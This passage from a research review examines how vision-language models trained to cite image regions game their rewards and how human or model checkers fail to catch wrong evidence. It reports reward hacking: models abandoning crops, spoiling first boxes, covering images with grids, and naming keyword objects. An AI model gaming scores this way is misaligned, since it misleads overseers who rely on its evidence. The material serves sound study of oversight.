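*From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern. Rewarding each zoom increased the number of zooms without making them more accurate, and often made the answers worse. When rewarded only for its answers, the model zoomed more at first and then almost stopped. It still answered 87.6% of V\* Bench correctly, close to the 90.4% of the paper's best version. The difference between the two versions is much larger for an overseer who cannot see the image, because the one rewarded only for answers leaves almost nothing to check.

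Penalising bad crops can also make a model stop cropping. Wang and colleagues gave a positive reward if a crop's IoU with the annotated region exceeded a threshold, a negative reward if it did not, and zero if there was no crop. Before training, only 28.2% of the model's crops hit the evidence. If the reward were +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss, the average crop would score 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, so the model would score higher by not cropping.

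With a threshold of 0.5, almost all early crops failed and the model stopped cropping. With a threshold of 0.2, the model kept cropping, but weak crops also earned rewards, and 75.5% of its crops hit the evidence. That share rose to 87.3% when the researchers started with a lenient standard and tightened it as the model improved. They also penalised repeated crops, and the final model made 1.04 crops per answer, down from 2.65 before training.

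When Hou and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model exploited the reward for tool use if it was easy to earn, and avoided the tool once penalties applied.

### Spoiled first attempts

Rewarding improvement can make a model's first attempt worse. Mehrab and colleagues had a model draw a box, criticise it and draw another. In one version, they rewarded the increase in IoU from the first box to the last. A model whose last box scores 0.8 then receives a reward of 0.1 if its first box scored 0.7, but 0.8 if its first box scored 0. The first box's IoU rose initially, then collapsed towards zero. Their final design also rewards the first box and compares the last one with a box from a separate model.

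This case and the others in this section show optimisation finding loopholes, but they do not show intent to deceive, even though Mehrab and colleagues call these first boxes "deliberately poor" and a person who behaved this way would be cheating. The update rule makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not the model represents the checker or what the checker will believe. None of these experiments looked for such a representation.

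### One target under three scores

Suppose an image is 1000 by 1000 pixels and the target is a 100 by 100 square. One model draws a 120 by 120 box around the target. Another draws a box around the whole image. A third covers the image with a grid of 100 boxes, each 100 by 100, and the target happens to fill one of them exactly.

Besides IoU and IoGT, the table includes best-match averaging, a score that some developers have used when there are several true regions. For each of M true regions G, it takes the highest IoU that any of the model's boxes P achieves, and averages the results:

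(1/M) × Σⱼ maxᵢ IoU(Pᵢ, Gⱼ)

For IoU and IoGT, the whole grid counts as a single region.

| Answer | IoU | IoGT | Best-match average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of 120 by 120 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Whole image | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Grid of 100 boxes | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, only the careful box passes under IoU. All three answers pass under IoGT, which cannot be used to rank them. Under the best-match average, the whole image fails, but the grid scores higher than the careful box, even though a checker who received its 100 crops would have to search the entire image.

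The grid works less well when the target lies across several cells. In the worst case, the target overlaps four cells equally and the best IoU falls to 0.14. The model can fix this by using more boxes. With 2,116 boxes of the same size at intervals of 20 pixels, at least one has an IoU of 0.68 or more wherever the target lies.

IoU of the combined region is also flawed because it ignores the number of objects. If two workers stand side by side and each fills a 100 by 100 square, a single 200 by 100 box gets a perfect score. Training on this score therefore doesn't encourage a model to point to each worker separately.

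### Geometric repairs

Lu and colleagues replaced the best-match average when they trained PreciseDoc to cite evidence in documents. Their program pairs boxes with true regions one to one, choosing the pairs with the greatest total IoU. It takes the share of pairs whose IoU exceeds a threshold and subtracts

|N_pred − N_true| / N_pred

If a model draws five nearly identical boxes around one target, only one can count, and the other four lower the score from 1 to 0.2.

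*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to find flaws in AI-generated images and scored its boxes on completeness and compactness, with a penalty for boxes that overlapped heavily. Completeness is the share of the flawed area that the boxes together cover. Compactness is the share of each box that shows a flaw, averaged over the boxes.

The next table shows these measures for the same 100 by 100 target, with a threshold of 0.5 for the one-to-one score. It adds three answers to those in the earlier table.

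| Answer | One-to-one score with penalty | Completeness | Compactness | Overlap between boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of 120 by 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | None |
| Whole image | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | None |
| Grid of 100 boxes | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | None |
| Five copies of the 120 by 120 box | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Total |
| One pixel inside the target | 0.00 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | None |
| Neat box around the wrong object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |

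One-to-one matching with a penalty for extra boxes rejects every bad answer in the table, but it depends on complete annotations. If two places in a document support an answer and the annotator marked only one, a model that cites both loses half its score. Lu and colleagues' formula penalizes omissions even more heavily. If a model gives one correct box when there are five true regions, the formula yields 1 − 4/1 = −3. This presumably becomes 0, since the paper states that the reward lies between 0 and 1.

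**Area penalties** stop a model from citing the whole image, but they can also cut out context. Liu and colleagues tested this on HR-Bench 4K questions that involve several objects. When the model was rewarded for small crops, its crops were sufficient for 32.3% of these questions, compared with 61.3% when it could crop the whole image. An overseer who wants to see the whole rim of a shaft needs a large crop, which a model trained under an area penalty has learned to avoid.

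**Overlap penalties** discourage duplicate boxes but not the grid, whose boxes don't overlap. They also penalize some honest answers. If one worker stands partly in front of another, accurate boxes around both will overlap.

An overseer without the image can detect many of these answers from the coordinates alone. A simple program can count the boxes, add up their area and look for duplicates. It cannot detect a neat box around the wrong object, because the number and size of the boxes are normal. Training can penalise that box only if somebody has annotated the correct one or a judge looks at the crop.

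### A judge that sees only the crop

Hou and colleagues chose a judge, since annotations are expensive and many tasks have none. CodeV crops images by writing short programs. For each crop, a judge model receives the question and the crop and decides whether the crop gives any useful evidence. The judge does not see the model's reasoning or code, because early experiments showed that judging those directly was expensive and unreliable. The total reward is

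λ₁ × answer score + λ₂ × average crop score

with λ₂ smaller than λ₁, so that correct answers still matter most.

The judge's instructions favour crops that mainly show the relevant object, so a huge or cluttered crop usually gets a low score. Invalid coordinates and repeated crops that change nothing count against the model. For tasks that need no search of the image, the researchers set the crop score close to zero to avoid rewarding pointless crops.

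The table shows the share of all questions that each model answered correctly with at least one crop that GPT-4o judged relevant. Total accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | V\* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 34.1% (79.6%) | 20.1% (70.1%) | 7.6% (68.5%) |
| DeepEyes | 49.7% (84.8%) | 24.7% (73.1%) | 6.7% (69.1%) |
| CodeV | 68.0% (84.8%) | 33.5% (76.1%) | 13.3% (71.3%) |

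CodeV's crops are better on all three tests, but on the largest images it still gives most of its correct answers without a relevant crop. GPT-4o judged the crops by nearly the same criterion as the judge used in training, so part of the improvement may come from CodeV learning that criterion.

Like GPT-4o's test, the judge accepts a crop that contains one relevant object, even if the crop doesn't settle the answer. The judge also has no information about what lies outside the crop, so it would accept a crop of the fenced side of a half-fenced shaft. Rewarding relevant crops also doesn't ensure that the model uses them. In the intervention tests, CodeV often answered that it didn't see an object that its crop showed.

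Judges that see only crops can also accept crops that don't contain enough evidence. GPT-4o correctly answered 55.3% of the V\* Bench questions about relations between objects using crops from Liu and colleagues' fully trained model, but human annotators considered the crops sufficient for only 38.2%. The questions are multiple-choice, so GPT-4o may have guessed some of the answers. A judge that guesses correctly during training rewards a crop that doesn't support the answer.

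### Training against a fallible referee

A referee's error rate on ordinary outputs may not predict its error rate after training. Suppose a referee wrongly accepts 2% of crops without a harness, but 60% of those that show a backpack. Backpacks are rare among the crops at first, so a test finds few errors. But training rewards crops of backpacks far more often than other wrong crops, so the model learns to produce them when it cannot find a harness. The referee then accepts a larger share of wrong crops, even though it has not changed.

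In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in models that state their evidence in words. In their main task, a model sees an image and a question and must either answer or refuse the request as risky. They varied the reward and used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge which responses were reward hacking. The table gives the rates for a 2-billion-parameter model.

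| Reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the response, favouring refusals | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Added: keywords from the reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Added: keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Checking the answer helped, but the keyword check of visual evidence made matters worse. The model could earn the bonus by naming relevant-sounding objects, even without looking at them. For chart questions, Yao and colleagues instead used a vision-language model to judge the evidence, which reduced hacking. The two checks ran on different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the type of check.

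Larger models hacked less under the crudest reward. The 32-billion-parameter model hacked in 18.3% of clear cases, but its responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

These rates do not carry over directly to pointers, because evidence in words is easier to fake than a region that a tool cuts from the file. In the SER experiments on video, the referee did look at boxes, and doubling the weight of its score made the boxes' overlap with the true regions collapse. This shows that a referee's approval can fail to track the accuracy of boxes during training, but not that the model had found wrong regions that looked convincing.

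Developers can watch for such a split by using a stronger judge whose scores don't count toward the reward. Yao and colleagues take the responses whose reward rose during training and measure what share of them this judge classifies as hacking. If that share is higher than among all responses, the reward gains are concentrated in bad responses. For pointers, the outside judge could be a person who inspects a random sample of the crops whose scores rose during training.

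## Studies of checkers who cannot see or interpret the cited evidence

Inspecting a sample of crops helps only if the person doing it can judge what the crops show. A blind person cannot see them. Someone without medical training can see a crop of an X-ray but cannot tell a tumour from a normal shadow. A radiologist can read the X-ray but may accept a wrong diagnosis because a box around part of the lung makes the diagnosis look well founded. These checkers need different remedies, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

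### How blind people check image descriptions

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about apps that describe photographs. Many tested an app in situations where they already knew the answer, to learn what errors it makes. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it named brands that the bar did not sell.

Others used touch or sound. An app described one packet as possibly an ice pop, but the user could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Some asked sighted people in passing. When Be My AI reported a vending machine in a staff room, one participant doubted it and asked a colleague, who confirmed the machine was there. Participants also compared descriptions from different apps, but this did not always resolve their doubts. For one photograph of a room, one app mentioned a clock and another a hat, and the user could not tell which was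 right.

Some errors cannot be detected by touch or hearing. The app Seeing AI read the date "10/01" aloud as October 1st in a document that meant January 10th. The date sounded reasonable, and only the original characters would have shown that the app had interpreted them.

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many errors people catch. They sent 15 packaged products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision participants, with a phone app trained to recognise those products. Participants photographed each product, heard the app's answer and judged whether it was right, then repeated the task in a different order. The table shows the average number of trials per participant.

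| | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected the name |
|---|---|---|
| App was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| App was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

Participants accepted about 96% of the app's correct names and caught 49% of its errors on average, so their checks were nearly complete but not sound. The share of errors they caught varied widely between people. Checking still helped a little, since about 86% of the names they accepted were right, compared with 76% of all the names the app gave. They could not use touch to distinguish products such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, which have the same shape and weight.

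With practice, participants decided faster in the second round, but the share of errors they caught did not change significantly. They also became less certain, mainly because the app gave inconsistent names to similar products.

When the app answered "Don't know", participants took another photograph. Most often they turned the product to show a different side, and sometimes they moved the camera or changed the background. But the app gave this answer only when its confidence was low, so participants had no reason to try again when it confidently gave a wrong name.

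*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools. More than half said they rarely or never verified product descriptions with a sighted person. The error respondents reported most often was an accurate description that left out critical information, such as the type of beans in a can.

Garg and colleagues also tested four vision-language models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of products. The best, GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98% of products in clear photographs, but 75% in photographs that were blurred, badly framed or otherwise flawed. Newer models may do better, but they cannot read a label outside the frame.

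### Comparing several descriptions

Chen and colleagues tested whether software could do the work of comparing apps. They collected nine descriptions of each image, three from each of three models. A language model then split the descriptions into small claims and summarized which claims matched across the models, which conflicted and which appeared in only some models' descriptions. It also merged the descriptions into one text that kept the alternatives, such as "a marble or glass top".

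Fifteen blind and low-vision participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. Each saw three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the summary and merged text. The table gives totals for all participants, except in the last two rows.

| | Single description | List of nine | Summary and merged text |
|---|---|---|---|
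| False claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| All flags per image, including opinions and irrelevant remarks | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the summary as with a single description. The share of errors they caught did not necessarily rise as much, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. The flags do not seem to have become less accurate. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, 13 of 104 flags were mistaken with the summary, compared with 5 of 23 with a single description.

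When participants had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreement between them, which prompted 112 of the 118 flags in the summary condition. They would therefore miss an error that all three models made, and could suspect a correct detail that appeared in only one description. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania on a map because some descriptions did not mention Romania.

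The cues in a single description were worse. Participants mostly looked for missing details and hesitant wording. One participant considered the description of a chart very reliable because it never used words like "perhaps", but the number of factual errors in descriptions of that chart was among the highest in the study.

The lower reliability ratings were appropriate because Chen and colleagues chose difficult or ambiguous images. On easy images, the same summary might make users doubt descriptions that are almost entirely correct.

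### What coordinates would add for a blind user

None of these studies gave participants coordinates, so the benefits below are predictions.

Coordinates could show whether two apps disagree. If the boxes for the "clock" and the "hat" nearly coincide, the apps are probably describing the same object, and at least one is wrong. If the boxes are far apart, the room may contain both objects. Similarly, a box around Romania would show that one model had described a part of the map that the others skipped, rather than contradicted them.

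A user who is near the object could also compare positions by touch. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study knew a grill's controls well enough to notice that Be My AI had listed the buttons in the wrong order. With a box for each button, someone less familiar with the grill could run a finger along the panel and check that the number and spacing of the buttons match the boxes.

For a photograph of something out of reach, a phone could vibrate or speak when the user's finger crosses a box on the screen. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites earlier work in which ImageExplorer, a system for exploring images by touch in several layers, made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than captions did.

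If a box ends exactly at the photograph's edge, the user would know that the object may be cut off and that an ingredient list may therefore be incomplete. A tool could also crop the photograph to the part that needs checking and send only that to a sighted person. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants did something similar by hand, asking a parent where to point the camera to capture the amount due on a bill but not the account number.

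Coordinates would not tell the user whether a can holds Coca-Cola or Diet Coke, because the box would be the same for both. They would also reveal only some omissions. A large area without boxes might prompt a question, although it could just be a blank wall. If the description omitted an allergy warning on a label, the label's box would still cover the warning, so the coordinates would show no gap.

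In *Beyond Being Accurate*, ten blind and low-vision participants listened to descriptions of 3D models, asked questions and rebuilt the models in clay. The descriptions gave participants a general impression of the models, but often not enough to specify a change, because participants did not know which features to ask about.

### Crops that a checker can see but not read

Suppose a model marks a faint line in a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's frequencies change over time, as evidence that a machine's bearing is failing. An overseer who has never read a spectrogram can see the line but would probably react the same way to any other line, so their approval is only weak evidence that the model is right.

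With a model as the judge, researchers can test this by editing the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* examines nine vision-language models that judge written reasoning about images, and compares two measures. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) starts with reasoning that contains one false claim about the image, and an edit to the image that makes the claim true:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after this edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

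The second term removes changes unrelated to the content. The other measure, grounded-error detection (GEDR), uses only the original image. It is the share of cases in which the judge scores correct reasoning above the same reasoning with a false visual claim.

One test used maps of the United States with a single state highlighted. If the state is Wyoming, for example, one piece of reasoning gives the capital as Cheyenne and the other as Denver, without naming the state. The edited map highlights Colorado instead, which makes "Denver" correct. Llama-3.2-Vision scored the correct reasoning higher for all 22 original maps, so its GEDR was 1.00. But its verdict on the false reasoning did not change for any edited map, so its VGS was 0.00.

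The GEDR shows that the judge does not ignore the map, though an auditor who saw only the VGS would conclude that it does. A judge that never looked at the map could favour the correct reasoning no more than about half the time by chance, and the highest rate in trials without images was 64%.

A verdict can change only if the judge's reading of the image changes, so the VGS cannot exceed the share of edits that change that reading. When an edit leaves the reading unchanged, the VGS does not show whether the judge could not make out the altered detail or detected it but gave more weight to what it expected.

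The scoring method may also have contributed to the result on the maps. In a further experiment with open models, the underlying scores sometimes changed, but not enough to change the verdict. The example therefore shows that a low VGS can be a false alarm, but not that poor perception caused it.

Under the paper's assumptions, the two measures also give an estimate of how many edits the judge misses:

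missed edits = GEDR − VGS − share of verdicts that change after a harmless re-encoding

On the two larger image sets, one of charts and one designed to provoke visual mistakes, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits involving details it could otherwise read. In six of 36 combinations of judge and test, the VGS was below 0.20 but the GEDR was above 0.5, so it would have been a mistake to reject those judges for ignoring the image.

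The link to visibility is less certain, because larger changes to a bar in a chart did not reliably produce more new verdicts for three of the four judges tested.

Qwen3-VL-8B scored low on both measures for charts, with 0.04 for VGS and 0.21 for GEDR. This judge is therefore unsuitable for checking charts, whether the cause is that it doesn't use the image or that it can't interpret it.

A person could take a similar detection test before checking anything. The tester would show them spectrograms with known contents, each with a true and a false claim, and count how often they picked the true one. If they were right no more than half the time, their approval would add no evidence for the model's claims. A larger crop would not help, because they lack the training to interpret it.

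### Passing the crop to somebody else

A program can sometimes turn the evidence into a form that the overseer understands. It can play the sound behind a spectrogram. For a satellite image with a near-infrared band, which people cannot see, it can compute a standard vegetation index:

(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Healthy leaves reflect much more near-infrared than red light, so a high value suggests living plants. The overseer can read the number without interpreting the band, but has to trust the sensor's calibration and whoever decided what counts as high.

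An overseer usually needs an expert or a second model to interpret an X-ray. The overseer then has to trust that the expert is skilled and honest and that the answer arrives unaltered. This still means relying on someone else's account of the input, but the problem is easier because the expert answers a narrow question about one crop and need not have any stake in the first model's claim. A second model may share the first one's errors, as the tests of automatic checkers showed.

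An overseer who cannot read X-rays can still measure how well a radiologist checks a model's claims about them, by mixing in claims known to be false. If the radiologist rejects 18 of 20 planted claims, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The radiologist must not be able to tell which claims were planted, and the planted claims should resemble the model's real mistakes. The overseer also has to trust whoever established that the planted claims were false.

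Passing on a crop also exposes its contents to someone else. Garg and colleagues asked users what they would do when personal privacy mattered most, and 56% said they would mostly or almost always use only AI, partly to avoid embarrassment in front of another person. When data security mattered most, 47% said they would mostly rely on people. One respondent called the choice a catch-22, because an AI service may store the photograph and a person may copy down what it shows.

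### When a marked region wins too much trust

People who can see and read the evidence may still accept a claim too easily because it comes with a pointer, and they may not notice when the pointer is wrong. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a model, ViGoRL, to attach a point to each step of its reasoning. They rewarded correct answers and valid coordinates, but did not check whether the points marked the right objects.

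The researchers then showed 20 participants single sentences from the model's reasoning about real photographs, each with a blue circle 100 pixels wide at the cited point. Participants judged whether the circle overlapped the region the sentence described. They judged 72.8% of the points accurate (95% confidence interval 66.8% to 78.7%).

The test was lenient because any overlap counted, and the researchers excluded "unsure" answers. Even so, all three points in a chain would be accurate only about 39% of the time if the errors were independent.

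Ten participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much the circle helped them understand what the sentence referred to. The ratings averaged 3.81 when the circle was in the right place and 2.26 when it was misplaced. People can therefore recognise many misplaced pointers in everyday photographs when they see the whole image. But participants were not asked whether they believed the sentence, so the study does not measure misplaced trust. A correctly placed circle can make a false statement easier to understand and perhaps more convincing. Sarch and colleagues warn that plausible but incorrect reasoning could lead users to trust the model too much.

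To measure such trust, a study must show people both right and wrong advice, because a mark can raise overall accuracy while leading people to accept more wrong advice. Suppose doctors accept 80% of an AI's correct diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones. With a box around the supposed abnormality, they accept 90% of the correct diagnoses and 45% of the wrong ones. For simplicity, assume that doctors who reject a wrong diagnosis find the right one, and that doctors who reject a correct diagnosis get the case wrong.

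| Share of AI diagnoses that are correct | Doctors' accuracy without the box | Doctors' accuracy with the box |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| 60% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 72.5% |

In every row, the box makes doctors accept 50% more wrong diagnoses. A trial with a very accurate AI would still show that the box helped.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested only correct advice. Physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with this advice, with or without marks showing where the condition was visible. As the title states, physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited. These doctors most need help reading an X-ray, and are probably also the least able to reject a misleading mark. Because the advice was never wrong, the study cannot show whether doctors used the marks to examine the evidence or simply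 agreed with the advice.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was about as accurate as an expert. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes the study's local explanations, which directed the physician to a specific area of the X-ray, and its global explanations, which gave more general reasoning and similar images from earlier patients.

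Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of the effect. An overseer therefore cannot rule out undue influence by asking checkers whether the box swayed them. Paul Yi, a senior author of the study, warned radiologists in RSNA's account not to rely too much on the computer, because it is not always right.

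Studies of explanations for clinicians have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. These counts cover explanations of all kinds, not just marked regions. The review also reports cases in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, which is what an overseer would want.

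Higher trust is not evidence of better checking. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, another review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. In one of them, a tool highlighted the areas of pathology images that determined how confident its prediction was, and 70% of the physicians surveyed said this increased their trust. Such a tool could increase physicians' trust just as much when it highlights the wrong tissue.

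The wording around a mark may also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study of written explanations for radiologists by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues. Radiologists performed best at diagnosis, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it gave step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors are familiar with that format.

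One precaution is to have the radiologist read the X-ray before seeing the AI's diagnosis or box, and then compare that reading with the AI's output. This keeps the first reading independent of the AI, but it takes as long as reading the X-ray without help. Showing only the box saves some of that time but still directs attention to one place, so the radiologist may overlook a second abnormality elsewhere in the lung.
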